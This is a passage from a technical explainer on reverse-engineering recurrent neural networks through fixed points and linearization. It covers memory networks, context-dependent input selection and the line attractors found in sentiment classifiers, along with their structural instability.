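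The left eigenvector therefore determines how much of an input enters a mode, and the right eigenvector determines the direction in which the network holds it. The eigenvalues alone don't determine how large the response to an input will be. If the 0.5 in the top right corner becomes 5, the eigenvalues are still 1 and 0.5, but the left eigenvector of the lasting mode is now (1, 10), and the input (0, 1) ends up as (10, 0). A matrix is non-normal if its eigenvectors are not at right angles to one another, and temporary growth is typical of such matrices.

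At a saddle, the left eigenvector of the growing mode shows which way the state will leave. The two-dimensional system with attractors at (1, ½) and (−1, −½) has this matrix of derivatives at its saddle (0, 0):

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0.5 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The system runs in continuous time, so the mode with eigenvalue of about 0.37 grows and the mode with eigenvalue of about −1.37 decays. The left eigenvector of the growing mode is proportional to (1, 0.73). Its dot product with the starting state (0.1, −0.1) is about +0.03, and with (0.1, −0.2) it is about −0.05. The signs differ, which is consistent with the two states reaching opposite attractors in the full system.

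### The memory and sine-wave networks

Sussillo and Barak computed these modes for the networks they had trained. For their 1,000-unit network that stores three bits, they linearized around all 26 fixed points their search had found. Eight were the attractors that hold the memories. Two had four unstable directions each, and the remaining 16 were saddles with one unstable direction and 999 stable ones.

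Such a saddle draws in states from a large region and sends them out along one line, in either direction. When Sussillo and Barak started the network just to either side of a saddle, it settled into a different memory each time. The saddles thus mark the boundaries between memories, and a pulse flips a bit if it carries the state across a boundary. Some pairs of memories had more than one saddle between them, which doesn't happen in networks designed by hand to store eight patterns.

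To test this account, Sussillo and Barak varied the size of the input pulse for the switch from (−1, −1, −1) to (1, −1, −1) in small steps from 0 to 1. As the pulse grew, the state came closer to the saddle before returning to the old memory, until the pulse was large enough to move the state to the new one. This is good evidence that the saddle sets the threshold for this switch, though they describe the test for only one of the 24 possible single-bit switches. The two points with four unstable directions appeared to connect three memories each, but Sussillo and Barak saw "no obvious utility" in them, which suggests that a trained network can contain fixed points unrelated to its task.

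The sine-wave network is a harder case for linearization because its state circles at a distance from any fixed point. It has 200 units and receives one of 51 constant inputs, each representing a frequency between 0.1 and 0.6 radians per unit of time. The fixed point in the middle of each cycle has two unstable directions and 198 stable ones. The inputs for the four lowest frequencies each have another fixed point outside the cycle, which Sussillo and Barak set aside.

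The two unstable directions belong to a complex pair of eigenvalues, $a \pm ib$. In continuous time, such a pair makes the state spiral, growing at rate $a$ and rotating at $b$ radians per unit of time. For all 51 inputs, $b$ closely matched the frequency the network was supposed to produce, though Maheswaranathan and colleagues, who later trained thousands of networks on this task, found small but systematic deviations between the two. Sussillo and Barak also found that the linear term in the expansion was at least twice as large as the quadratic one along every cycle. But under the linear approximation the spiral would grow forever, so the nonlinearity must keep the wave at a constant height.

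Sussillo and Barak used only linear systems to simulate how the network that averages its last two pulses responds after a pulse. At each time step, they used the linear system for the nearest of 2,000 slow points. These points lie on a two-dimensional sheet. At every one, two of the 100-unit network's modes had eigenvalues near zero and the other 98 decayed quickly, as one would expect of a network that stores two numbers. When a pulse arrives, the network must store its value and move the previous value into second place. The mean squared error was 0.0067 for the new value and 0.074 for the one that moved, which correspond to typical errors of about 0.08 and 0.27 in a task whose pulses range from −1 to 1. The linear systems therefore reproduce the storage of a new value well, but the transfer of the old one only roughly.

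### Selecting one input and ignoring another

In a single linear system, the effects of the inputs add up, so one input can't change the effect of another. Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, studied a task that requires this kind of interaction. Two macaque monkeys watched a cloud of coloured moving dots. Depending on a cue, they had to report either the main direction of motion or the main colour, and ignore the other. The experimenters recorded from the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in decisions, while the monkeys did the task.

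The recordings suggest that the irrelevant signal is not blocked before it arrives, at least for motion. In the first monkey analysed, strong motion that the animal was supposed to ignore moved the neural activity further than moderate motion that it was supposed to use, but hardly affected its choice. For colour, the second monkey's data were ambiguous.

Mante and colleagues then trained a recurrent network on a similar task. The network received two noisy input streams, for motion and colour, and a constant context input that indicated which stream was relevant. At the end of each trial it had to output +1 or −1 according to that stream. They searched for fixed points separately for each context, with the streams switched off, and found that the fixed points formed a line in both contexts. At each point, one eigenvalue was close to zero and all the others were strongly negative, as expected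 for a line attractor in continuous time. The right eigenvector of the slow mode pointed towards the neighbouring fixed points, and each line had a stable attractor at either end, one for each choice.

Setting the network on a fixed point and giving it a one-millisecond pulse of motion or colour showed how it picked the right stream. Motion pulses moved the state along the line by a similar distance in both contexts. The state then relaxed further along the line in the motion context, but returned to roughly where it had started in the colour context. Colour pulses showed the reverse pattern.

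The left eigenvector of the slow mode, which Mante and colleagues call the selection vector, explains this. It overlapped strongly with the relevant input and was orthogonal to the irrelevant one at fixed points all along both lines. The lines pointed in nearly the same direction in both contexts.

The two-unit example can do the same with one change. If a motion pulse is (1, 1) and a colour pulse is (1, −1), both move the state by 1 along the storage direction. With the matrix $J$ from before, the left eigenvector is (1, 1), so the network ends up storing 2 from the motion pulse and 0 from the colour pulse. If context changes the top-right entry of $J$ from 0.5 to −0.5, the right eigenvector is still (1, 0), but the left one becomes (1, −1), so the network stores 0 from the motion pulse and 2 from the colour pulse.

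The weights of a trained network don't change from trial to trial, so context has to act through the slopes in the matrix $D$. The context input shifts the fixed points to another part of the state space, where some units are in the steep part of their activation function and others are in the flat part. A unit in the flat part responds only weakly to changes in its input. If a signal reaches the line through some units that push the state one way and others that push it the other way, moving one group into the flat part can reverse the signal's overall effect.

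Mante and colleagues also trained two variants of the network, and neither developed a proper line attractor. One was trained to produce an output that drifted towards a decision even without evidence, and its line of slow points drifted too. The other was trained on strong signals without noise, so evidence didn't have to be added up for long, and it formed a saddle between two attractors. Both still selected their input through the left eigenvector, so this mechanism doesn't depend on a perfect line. The variants also show that training on a slightly different version of a task can yield different fixed points.

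### Changing the selection or changing the input

The amount that a mode stores is the dot product of its left eigenvector and the input's immediate effect, so context could alter either factor. With $s$ for the selection vector and $i$ for the immediate effect, Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, split the difference between two contexts as follows:

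$$\Delta(s \cdot i) = \bar{s} \cdot \Delta i + \Delta s \cdot \bar{i}$$

Bars denote averages over the two contexts, and $\Delta$ denotes the difference between the contexts. The first term is the contribution from the change in input, and the second is from the change in the selection vector.

Mante and colleagues attributed the whole effect of context to the selection vector, but this followed from their choice of coordinates. A network's state can be written as each unit's total input, before the activation function, or as its output, after the function. *Brief technical note on linearizing recurrent neural networks* (Pagan, Valente and colleagues, 2023) compares the two. If $W$ is the recurrent weight matrix and $D$ is the diagonal matrix of the activation function's slopes at the fixed point, the recurrent Jacobian is $WD$ in the first version and $DW$ in the second. Both have the same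 eigenvalues and describe the same trajectories, but their eigenvectors differ by factors of $D$. An external input $u$ enters as $u$ in the first version and as $Du$ in the second. Mante and colleagues used the first, in which the input is the same in every context by construction, so any effect of the slopes on the input appears as a change in the selection vector.

Pagan, Tang and colleagues repeated the analysis on 1,000 newly trained networks, using unit outputs as coordinates. Most of the solutions still relied mainly on a changed selection vector, so the original conclusion about trained networks holds. They then built networks that solved the task with any chosen mixture of the two terms, which showed that training had found only part of the range of possible solutions. The averaged trajectories of all the constructed networks resembled the recordings from animals.

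The two-unit example shows why position along the line can't always distinguish the explanations. If context flips the sign of the coupling, a motion pulse of (1, 1) in the colour context moves unit 1 through the values 1, 0.5 and 0.25 on its way to zero. Unit 1 goes through the same values if context leaves the matrix unchanged but changes the pulse to (1, −1). Position along the line would differ immediately only if context changed the part of the input that lies along the line. Zhang and colleagues likewise conclude that classical analysis of neural dynamics can't tell the main candidate explanations apart (*Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling*, 2025).

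Researchers can compute both factors from an artificial network's weights, but in an animal they have to infer them, and the answer is still open. In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) fitted linear models to the monkeys' neural activity and found two that performed equally well, one in which context changed the recurrent dynamics and one in which it slightly changed the inputs. Pagan, Tang and colleagues trained rats on a version of the task with sounds and recorded from seven of them. The speed at which context took effect along the line varied widely between these rats, and it even varied within a single rat depending on whether the animal was judging the sounds' location or pitch.

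## The line attractor in sentiment classifiers

The networks in the last section had to handle only a few inputs and store one or a few numbers. A network that classifies reviews by sentiment has to handle a large vocabulary, most of it irrelevant to the sentiment, and give a single answer at the end. Maheswaranathan and colleagues applied the same method to such networks, finding the fixed points and linearizing around them. They concluded that in nearly all cases the networks mainly count positive and negative words.

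### Twelve networks and four predictions

They trained four architectures (LSTM, GRU, UGRNN and vanilla RNN) on each of three datasets: 500,000 user reviews from Yelp, 50,000 strongly polarized film reviews from IMDB, and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which has 11,855 sentences from film reviews. For each of the twelve combinations, they analysed only the network that did best on a validation set, which is labelled text kept out of training. The measurements below come from their main example, the LSTM trained on Yelp, unless another network is named.

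Studying the best network makes sense if the aim is to explain good performance, but it doesn't show how much the result depends on the details of training. Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020) found that those details can matter when they trained similar networks on tasks with more than two classes in *The Geometry of Integration in Text Classification RNNs*. Strongly penalizing large weights could reduce the number of dimensions along which the slow points spread, and a weak penalty could increase it.

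Maheswaranathan and colleagues first examined the states that the LSTM visited while reading 1,000 test reviews. Two or three principal components captured about 90% of the variance. An untrained LSTM's states on the same reviews spread over many more dimensions, so the low dimensionality comes from training. In plots of single reviews, the state started near the centre and moved gradually towards one end for a positive prediction and towards the other for a negative one. Words like "amazing" and "great" moved it in the opposite direction from words like "bad" and "horrible", while neutral words hardly moved it.

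This is what a line attractor would produce, but it isn't the only possibility. A network with two separate attractors, one for each verdict, would also take its state from the centre to one of two ends. Maheswaranathan and colleagues therefore derived four more specific predictions from the line-attractor hypothesis:

1. The fixed points lie along a one-dimensional curve that points in the same direction as the readout.
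2. Every fixed point is attracting and marginally stable, which means that the state returns to the line if something pushes it off sideways but stays where it is along the line.
3. Near each fixed point, positive and negative words have clearly separable effects on the state.
4. The recurrent dynamics store these effects along the line.

### A curve of slow points

To check whether the network stays near fixed points while it works, they started it from randomly chosen states it had visited during test reviews and let it run without any words. The length of each step relative to the length of the state was often small to begin with and fell to almost zero within a few steps. So the LSTM is usually close to a fixed point during a review.

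They then searched for these states by minimization, with $q$ averaged over the $N$ entries of the state instead of halved:

$$q(h) = \tfrac{1}{N}\,\lVert h - F(h, 0) \rVert^2$$

With a cutoff of $10^{-8}$, Maheswaranathan and colleagues found about 500 points for each architecture, and other cutoffs gave similar results. For a state with 200 entries, the $10^{-8}$ cutoff allows a step of at most 0.0014. Even if every step went in the same direction, the state would drift by only 0.25 over 175 words, the average length of a Yelp review. In their plots, the states spread over roughly 16 units along the first principal component. The points are therefore slow enough for the task, even if they are not exactly fixed.

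The fixed points formed a curve when plotted along the first two principal components of the hidden states. These components also captured a very high share of the fixed points' variance, which suggests that the curve runs through the region the network uses. A two-dimensional plot can make a more complicated shape look like a curve, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues also applied locally linear embedding, which assigns coordinates to points according to their neighbours in the full state space. It gave each fixed point a single number between −1 and 1, and these numbers matched the order of the points along the plotted curve.

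The main direction of the curve, $m$, was close to the direction of the readout weights, so the position along the line was nearly the prediction itself, updated after every word. If the line had been at right angles to the readout, the network could have stored a number on it without affecting its current prediction.

Real reviews have a word at every step, so searching for fixed points with zero input is an idealization. A peer reviewer asked Maheswaranathan and colleagues whether "no input" should mean zero, the average neutral word or the average of all words. According to their paper, linearizing around the average of all words gives the same results. This isn't surprising, because that average vector has a length below 0.008, which is almost zero.

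### How long the network keeps its place

The second prediction concerns the eigenvalues of the recurrent Jacobian. Nearly all modes were stable, and only a few had eigenvalues close to 1 in magnitude. The slowest mode had a time constant of around 1,000 words, the next two had time constants of around 100, and the rest decayed faster. Over an average review of 175 words, a mode with a time constant of 1,000 decays to about 84% of its initial value, while one with a time constant of 100 decays to about 17%. Only the slowest mode can therefore keep the effect of the opening words mostly intact until the end of the review.

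In the LSTM, the slowest mode had a time constant of hundreds to thousands of words all along the curve. If the network had two separate attractors instead, all modes would normally decay quickly at each attractor, and the saddle between them would have a growing mode.

Part of this result follows from the first prediction, however. Suppose the fixed points form a smooth line and $h^*(s)$ is the fixed point at position $s$ along it. Then $F(h^*(s), 0) = h^*(s)$ for every $s$, and differentiating both sides gives:

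$$J^{\text{rec}}\,\frac{dh^*}{ds} = \frac{dh^*}{ds}$$

Along a line of exact fixed points, the direction of the line is always a right eigenvector of the recurrent Jacobian, with an eigenvalue of exactly 1. For a line of slow points, this holds approximately if the small remaining step changes little from one point to the next. Finding an eigenvalue near 1 is therefore mostly a check that the search worked. The decay of nearly all other modes is more informative, because it makes the line an attractor.

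Maheswaranathan and colleagues analysed only the slowest mode, although they think several modes probably contribute to the network's performance. The modes with time constants of around 100 could well matter for the later part of a review. At the end of the review, they still hold about 61% of what a word added to them 50 words earlier.

### How words move the state

To test the third prediction, they took lists of positive, negative and neutral words from a bag-of-words model, a linear classifier that learns one weight for each word and adds up the weights of the words in a review, regardless of their order. Words with large positive weights counted as positive, words with large negative weights as negative, and words with weights near zero as neutral.

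For each word they computed its immediate effect on the state, $J^{\text{inp}}x$. Positive and negative words pushed the state in opposite directions, and neutral words had much smaller effects. Any network that classifies reviews well has to respond differently to "great" and "awful", so this result alone is little evidence about the mechanism. It matters more whether the difference ends up in the slow mode, where it can last.

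They measured this with the input projection, $\ell_1 \cdot J^{\text{inp}}x$, which is the amount a word adds to the slowest mode. At each fixed point they averaged it separately over 100 positive, 100 negative and 100 neutral words. All along the line, the averages for positive and negative words had opposite signs, and those for neutral words were close to zero. A word like "great" therefore counts toward a positive classification whether the text so far has been full of praise or complaints.

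The right eigenvector $r_1$ has length 1, so the input projection is also the distance a word moves the state in the long run. Maheswaranathan and colleagues plot the averages for the Yelp LSTM on a scale from −0.3 to 0.3. The states spread over about 16 units, so a typical positive or negative word moves the state by at most about 2% of that range, and it takes many such words to reach either end.

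Larger input projections don't necessarily make a better classifier. A reviewer of Maheswaranathan and colleagues' paper noticed that on the Stanford sentences, the vanilla network seems to have larger projections than the LSTM but lower accuracy.

For the fourth prediction, they compared $r_1$ at every fixed point with the direction $m$ of the line. The overlap $r_1 \cdot m$, which is 1 if the two point the same way, was high across the fixed points. It was much higher than for random unit vectors, whose overlap with $m$ would typically be about 0.07 in 200 dimensions. This is a weak test, since the slow mode has to follow the line wherever the fixed points form one. But the comparison does show that the line is nearly straight, because a single direction $m$ fits $r_1$ at points all along it.

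The strongest evidence is how the separate directions align. The left eigenvector picks out the part of a word's effect that distinguishes positive from negative words. The network stores that part along the line, and the readout is sensitive to movement along it. The mathematics of line attractors doesn't guarantee either alignment, since a network could use a perfect line attractor to store the length of the review instead.

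### A review, word by word

A small example shows how the pieces work together. The numbers are invented, though the sizes of the pushes are similar to those in the Yelp LSTM. Take the two-unit network from the last section, with the recurrent Jacobian

$$J^{\text{rec}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The slow mode has an eigenvalue of 1, a left eigenvector of (1, 1) and a right eigenvector of (1, 0), so the line runs along the axis of unit 1. Suppose the readout weights are (4, 0), with no constant term, and the state starts on the line at (0, 0), where the readout is zero. The input is "Delicious soup, friendly staff, awful music."

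For "delicious", the chain goes as follows:

1. The network receives the vector $x$ that stands for the word.
2. The input Jacobian turns $x$ into an immediate push on the state, $J^{\text{inp}}x = (0.08, 0.14)$.
3. The dot product with the left eigenvector gives the part that will last: $0.08 + 0.14 = 0.22$.
4. The right eigenvector gives the direction in which the network stores it, so the lasting change is (0.22, 0).
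5. The readout multiplies this change by 4, so the word adds 0.88 to the score.

The other words follow the same route:

| Word | Immediate push | Input projection | Position on the line | Readout at that position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delicious | (0.08, 0.14) | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| soup | (0.05, −0.05) | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| friendly | (0.10, 0.05) | 0.15 | 0.37 | 1.48 |
| staff | (−0.03, 0.04) | 0.01 | 0.38 | 1.52 |
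| awful | (−0.06, −0.20) | −0.26 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| music | (0.02, −0.01) | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.52 |

The final score is above zero, so the network predicts a favourable review. The word "soup" changes the state, but the change has no component in the slow mode and fades within a few steps. A neutral word can therefore change many units at once without affecting the prediction.

The last two columns give the position where the state would settle if no more words came. Right after "music", the actual state is about (0.22, −0.09), because unit 2 is still passing part of the effect of "awful" on to unit 1. After a few steps without words, the state reaches (0.13, 0).

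In this linear picture the score is a sum with one term for each word. With $w$ for the readout weights and $c$ for the readout at the starting point, it is:

$$\text{score} \approx c + \sum_t \beta(x_t), \qquad \beta(x) = (w \cdot r_1)\,(\ell_1 \cdot J^{\text{inp}}x)$$

This is exactly the form of a bag-of-words model. The number $\beta(x)$ is the word's weight, which is 0.88 for "delicious" and −1.04 for "awful". Reading the review as "Awful music, friendly staff, delicious soup" gives the same final position.

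In the real LSTM, unlike in this example, the slowest eigenvalue isn't exactly 1, so stored evidence can fade. The Jacobians also change along the line, so the same word can have a somewhat different weight depending on what came before it.

### Where the linear picture fails

Maheswaranathan and colleagues checked how well the linear approximation predicts the LSTM's next state. At each word, they found the fixed point nearest the true state and used the Jacobians there to predict the next state. The predictions differed from the true next state by about 10% of its length.

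An error of 10% is small compared with the whole state, but not with the effect of a single word. If the state has a length of 5, the error is 0.5, which is more than a typical positive word adds to the slow mode. Most of the error might lie in directions that decay within a few words and so do little harm. But any part that lies along the line persists, and the next word's error adds to it.

When they ran the linearized dynamics for many steps without returning to the true state, the errors accumulated and the trajectories diverged from those of the LSTM. The linearized network was also much worse at classifying reviews, although they don't give a figure. They conclude that a single linearized system can't replace the LSTM in practice.

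A linear model that they trained directly on the reviews did far better than the linearized network, with an accuracy only around 3% below the LSTM's. Linear dynamics are therefore good enough for most of the task, and they attribute the linearized network's poor results to errors in the approximation. This is plausible because training can adjust a linear model to give the right scores at the end of a review, whereas the linearized network uses derivatives of a different update rule that nobody tuned for this purpose.

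Because of this failure, the explanation can describe which words push the state in which direction and how the network retains those pushes, but it can't reliably reproduce the LSTM's classification of a particular review. In *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021) identify the accumulation of errors and the difficulty of choosing which fixed point to linearize around as significant problems for the whole approach. They propose training the recurrent network together with a second model that switches between linear systems, which removes the need to search for fixed points afterwards. They tested this on two synthetic tasks, so it's not yet clear how much it would help with a sentiment network.

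### How accurate is counting?

If the networks only counted words, they should be about as accurate as a good bag-of-words model. Maheswaranathan and colleagues report the following accuracies on test data:

| Model | Yelp | IMDB | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-words | 93.37% | 88.53% | 79.74% |
| Vanilla RNN | 92.96% | 87.08% | 78.09% |
| UGRNN | 95.67% | 87.96% | 77.74% |
| GRU | 95.84% | 86.86% | 80.25% |
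| LSTM | 95.05% | 86.93% | 80.09% |

On Yelp, the three gated networks beat the bag-of-words model by 1.7 to 2.5 percentage points. The LSTM makes about a quarter fewer errors than the bag-of-words model, and the GRU more than a third fewer. Counting along a line can explain most of the networks' accuracy, but not why they beat a much simpler model. Maheswaranathan and colleagues acknowledge this and speculate that the gated networks have some further mechanism for phrases such as "not bad", which a pure count gets wrong.

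On IMDB, the bag-of-words model is more accurate than all four networks. It wins seven of the twelve comparisons in the table, including the one with the vanilla network on Yelp. Some of the differences on the Stanford sentences may be due to chance. The LSTM leads the bag-of-words model there by only 0.35 points, while an accuracy of 80% measured on 2,000 test sentences, for example, would have a standard error of about 0.9 points.

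The IMDB result is awkward for a study of what recurrent networks can do. A network with a line attractor has everything it needs to count words, yet these networks either counted less effectively than a linear classifier or counted well but made other mistakes that offset the benefit. One possible reason is that the IMDB set has only a tenth as many reviews as the Yelp set. Where a network does no better than a word count, counting may be all there is to explain, but finding a simple mechanism there is also less impressive.

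The follow-up study, *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, reports different figures for IMDB. The bag-of-words model reaches 89.47%. The LSTM reaches 91.59%, almost five points above its 2019 result, so its low score in 2019 was not due to a limit of the architecture. The GRU, the UGRNN and the vanilla network all come within 0.2 points of the bag-of-words model, so they gain almost nothing from processing the words of IMDB reviews in order.

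### What an intervention could add

Later researchers treat the line attractor as an established result. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists it among the lessons from recurrent networks, and *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) cites it as background for a similar analysis of networks that classify users' requests. But the original evidence is mostly descriptive. Maheswaranathan and colleagues recorded states, ran the network without input and computed derivatives, but they didn't move the state along the line mid-review to see the effect on the predicted sentiment.

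In *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models*, Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues (2026) simulated three models of how a brain might reach a decision. One had a single attractor, one had a line attractor and one had a pair of attractors. Because all three can produce trajectories that an observer can't tell apart, they occasionally set parts of the simulated state to chosen values and fitted models to the results. A nonlinear model recovered all three systems, but a linear one recovered only the first two and merged the pair of attractors into one fixed point.

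The problem is smaller for the Yelp LSTM because its eigenvalues come from its actual update rule, and they are good evidence against both alternatives. But they don't show how much the final classification depends on the line attractor. The readout may also use the modes with time constants of around 100 and the brief responses to the last few words, which the 2019 analysis left out.

One direct test would be to move the state a known distance along the line halfway through a review and then run the network on the remaining words. If the line stores the score, the final readout should shift by roughly the amount the linear approximation predicts, almost regardless of what those words are. Another test would be to move the state to the nearest point on the line after every word, which would erase everything except the stored score. If the counting happens along the line, accuracy should fall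 no lower than about the level of a bag-of-words model. The follow-up study intervened in a GRU, but it removed activity at right angles to the line to test how the network processes words such as "not".

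## How exact the line is, and when fixed points mislead

The slowest mode of the Yelp LSTM has a time constant of around 1,000 words, which corresponds to an eigenvalue of about 0.999. A true line attractor needs an eigenvalue of exactly 1 at every point along it. If no eigenvalue of $J^{\text{rec}}$ equals 1 at a fixed point, a state that deviates from that point by a small $\Delta h$ takes a step of about $(J^{\text{rec}} - I)\,\Delta h$, which can't be zero in any direction. Every nearby state therefore moves, so the fixed point can't be part of a line of fixed points.

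An eigenvalue of 1 at a single point isn't enough, as the one-unit tanh network with a recurrent weight of 1 shows.

### Why almost any change breaks the line

Neuroscientists call lines, rings and surfaces of this kind continuous attractors. *Trainability, Expressivity and Interpretability in Gated Neural ODEs* (2023) defines a continuous attractor as a connected manifold of fixed points to which states return after a push off it. Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, show how easily one breaks, using two units that inhibit each other:

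$$\dot u = -u + [1 - v]_+, \qquad \dot v = -v + [1 - u]_+$$

The brackets replace negative numbers with zero. Every state with $u + v = 1$ and no negative entry is a fixed point. The eigenvalue is 0 along this line and negative (−2) across it, as a line attractor in continuous time requires.

If each unit also inhibits itself with a weight of −0.02, and the mutual inhibition weakens from −1 to −0.99, the eigenvalue along the line becomes −0.03 and only one fixed point remains, in the middle. The state moves towards it with a time constant of about 33. If each unit instead excites itself with a weight of 0.01, and the mutual inhibition strengthens to −1.02, the eigenvalue becomes +0.03. The middle point is now a saddle, and the state drifts to an attractor at whichever end is nearer. Ságodi and colleagues calculate that a small random change to the four weights destroys the line with probability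 1, leaving one stable fixed point in three quarters of cases and three fixed points in the rest.

The same thing happens in larger networks. A small change in the weights adds a small drift at each position along the line, and the line survives only if that drift is zero everywhere. That is infinitely many conditions, and a network has a finite number of weights. Isolated fixed points remain where the drift changes direction, and if it never does, the state drifts slowly to one end. Mathematicians call such a system structurally unstable, and neuroscientists call this the fine-tuning problem.

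In a sentiment classifier, each way of breaking the line attractor would cause a different error. A single attractor in the middle would make old evidence fade, so the last sentences would count most. The first sentences would count most if there were an attractor at each end, because an early leaning toward positive or negative would grow without further evidence. A steady drift in one direction would bias the classification of long reviews, regardless of their content.

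### Can a GRU have an exact line?

Training adjusts weights only approximately, so one would expect trained networks to end up near a line attractor at best. Jordan, Sokół and Park (2021), in *Gated Recurrent Units Viewed Through the Lens of Continuous Time Dynamical Systems*, suspect that GRUs have no exact line to find. With $g$ for the update gate and $c$ for the candidate, they treat the GRU without input as an approximation of this continuous system:

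$$\dot h = (1-g)\odot(c-h)$$

Since $1-g$ is never quite zero, a GRU's fixed points are the states where $h = c$, and the update gate $g$ affects only how fast the state moves. Jordan and colleagues prove that a GRU with one unit has at most three fixed points. With two units, they found up to 11, but never a continuous line of them.

Jordan and colleagues trained two-unit GRUs to make 29-step-ahead predictions of a system with an exact line attractor. The trained network had isolated fixed points, each surrounded by a short stretch of very slow states, which they call a pseudo-line attractor. The readout can enlarge this stretch to cover the range the task needs. A two-unit GRU failed to reproduce a ring of fixed points, but the approximation improved as they increased the number of units to 16.

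They conclude that GRUs can't learn continuous attractors, "seemingly in any finite dimension". This is closer to a conjecture than a theorem, because the proof covers only one unit and the other evidence is a catalogue of small examples and a few training runs. The conclusion also matters little for networks that process reviews, which need only a line of limited length and a memory that lasts a few hundred words.

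Gates make such a near-line much easier to achieve. Suppose a unit's candidate stays at zero and its update gate is $\sigma(a)$. The time constant is then close to $e^a$, so $a = 6.9$ gives about 1,000 steps, and raising $a$ by 0.1 lengthens the memory by only about 10%. In contrast, if an ungated linear unit multiplies its value by 0.999 at each step, raising that factor by 0.1 makes the value double about every seven steps. *Theory of Gating in Recurrent Neural Networks* likewise reports that GRU-like networks become marginally stable in the limit where the gate is either fully open or fully shut. Jordan and colleagues point out that on a computer, a gate close enough to 1 can make the state's movement smaller than the rounding error, so the state stops altogether.

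### What an approximate line costs

Early evidence fades when the line is imperfect. The LSTM's slowest mode keeps 84% of it at the end of an average review, so five positive words at the start outweigh four equally strong negative words at the end, by 4.2 to 4. In the next two modes, which keep 17%, the same five words count for less than one negative word at the end.

The tolerance of the fixed-point search allows a second kind of error, a slow drift along the line. With the cutoff of $10^{-8}$, the state of a 256-unit network can drift by at most 0.0016 per word, or 0.28 over a review if every step points the same way. One strongly positive or negative word adds about as much to the slowest mode, so the drift could change the classification only of a review that was almost evenly balanced.

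A single time constant may also not describe the whole line. If every state on the line decayed towards one fixed point with a time constant of 1,000, its speed would grow by 0.001 for each unit of distance from that point. The LSTM's states spread over about 16 units, so the steps at the two ends would differ by about 0.016, but the tolerance allows a difference of at most 0.0032. If the accepted points cover most of that range, the slowest eigenvalue is probably a little below 1 in some places and a little above it in others, as it would be if the line had broken into several fixed points. The published time constants can't show whether this happens, because the formula gives the same value for slow growth as for slow decay. The figure of 84% therefore describes the dynamics near one point and may overstate how much a whole review loses.

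### The slow manifold that survives

Ságodi and colleagues argue that a broken line can be nearly as useful as an intact one. In the two-unit example, the fixed points change abruptly, but the state still moves quickly to a line and then only creeps along it. They explain this with a theorem by the mathematician Neil Fenichel, in a version for manifolds of fixed points. It has four conditions:

- The system runs in continuous time and its equations are smooth enough.
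- The fixed points form a manifold that is connected and compact, which means in one piece, of limited extent and including its edges.
- The manifold is normally hyperbolic. For an attractor, this means that the eigenvalues across it have real parts that stay clearly below zero everywhere, while those along it have real parts of zero.
- The change to the system is small enough.

Under these conditions, the changed system has a manifold of the same shape close to the old one. States on the new manifold stay on it, except possibly at its edges, and nearby states still approach it. States move along it slowly, at a speed proportional to the size of the change. The theorem doesn't determine which fixed points remain, and there is no general numerical threshold for a "small enough" change. Networks with rectified units aren't smooth, so the theorem applies to them only under an extra condition,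 which the two-unit example meets.

Ságodi and colleagues also prove a converse. If the fastest drift along such a slow manifold is $\eta$, some change to the system no larger than $\eta$ turns the manifold into an exact continuous attractor. The top speed therefore measures how far a network is from the ideal. It also limits the memory error. With $M$ for the manifold, $x_0$ for the stored state, $x(t, x_0)$ for the state after time $t$ and $\varphi$ for the drift along $M$:

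$$\frac{1}{\operatorname{vol} M}\int_M \lvert x(t,x_0)-x_0\rvert\,dx_0 \;\le\; t\,\lVert\varphi\rVert_\infty$$

The left side is the error averaged over all stored states, and the right side is the elapsed time multiplied by the top speed. In the two-unit network with weights of −0.02 and −0.99, the top speed is about 0.021. After 10 units of time the bound is 0.21, while the true average error is about 0.09. After 100 units the bound is 2.1, which is uninformative because it exceeds the length of the line. The LSTM's drift of 0.28 comes from the same multiplication.

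Ságodi and colleagues trained vanilla networks, LSTMs and GRUs with 64, 128 or 256 units to remember an angle. One task was to add up turning speeds, and the other was to remember a target on a circle. The networks they analysed had a slow ring of states, usually with stable fixed points and saddles alternating around it. Some instead had limit cycles near the ring, so the state kept moving slowly. At the training length of 256 steps, the networks' memory error stayed within the bound.

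Networks with different numbers of fixed points could perform equally well over those 256 steps. Later, once the state had settled, their average error was roughly inversely proportional to the number of fixed points. In a model of the fly's sense of direction, random changes to the weights left from 2 to 12 fixed points on the ring. The number of fixed points is therefore a poor basis for comparing how two networks work on sequences of ordinary length, but it matters for much longer ones.

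A network can also perform well at the trained length by using a different mechanism. In the 2019 version of *Gated recurrent units viewed through the lens of continuous time dynamical systems*, Jordan, Sokół and Park trained two-unit GRUs to read ten numbers and remember whether the first three were 1s or −1s. The other seven were noise. With moderate noise, the network formed two attractors, which can hold the answer indefinitely. With stronger noise, it formed a limit cycle and still made almost no errors, but the answer depended on where the state was on the cycle when the sequence ended.

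The results of Ságodi and colleagues support reading the sentiment networks as approximate line attractors, with two reservations. First, they added noise to the hidden state during training, which favours manifolds that attract nearby states. The network that Mante and colleagues trained without noise formed a saddle between two attractors instead. Second, the theory requires a clear gap between fast and slow modes. The Yelp LSTM has time constants of about 1,000 and 100 words, a tenfold gap, but even the faster mode is slow relative to a 175-word review. A slow surface with two or three dimensions might describe that network better than a line.

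### When the fixed point moves

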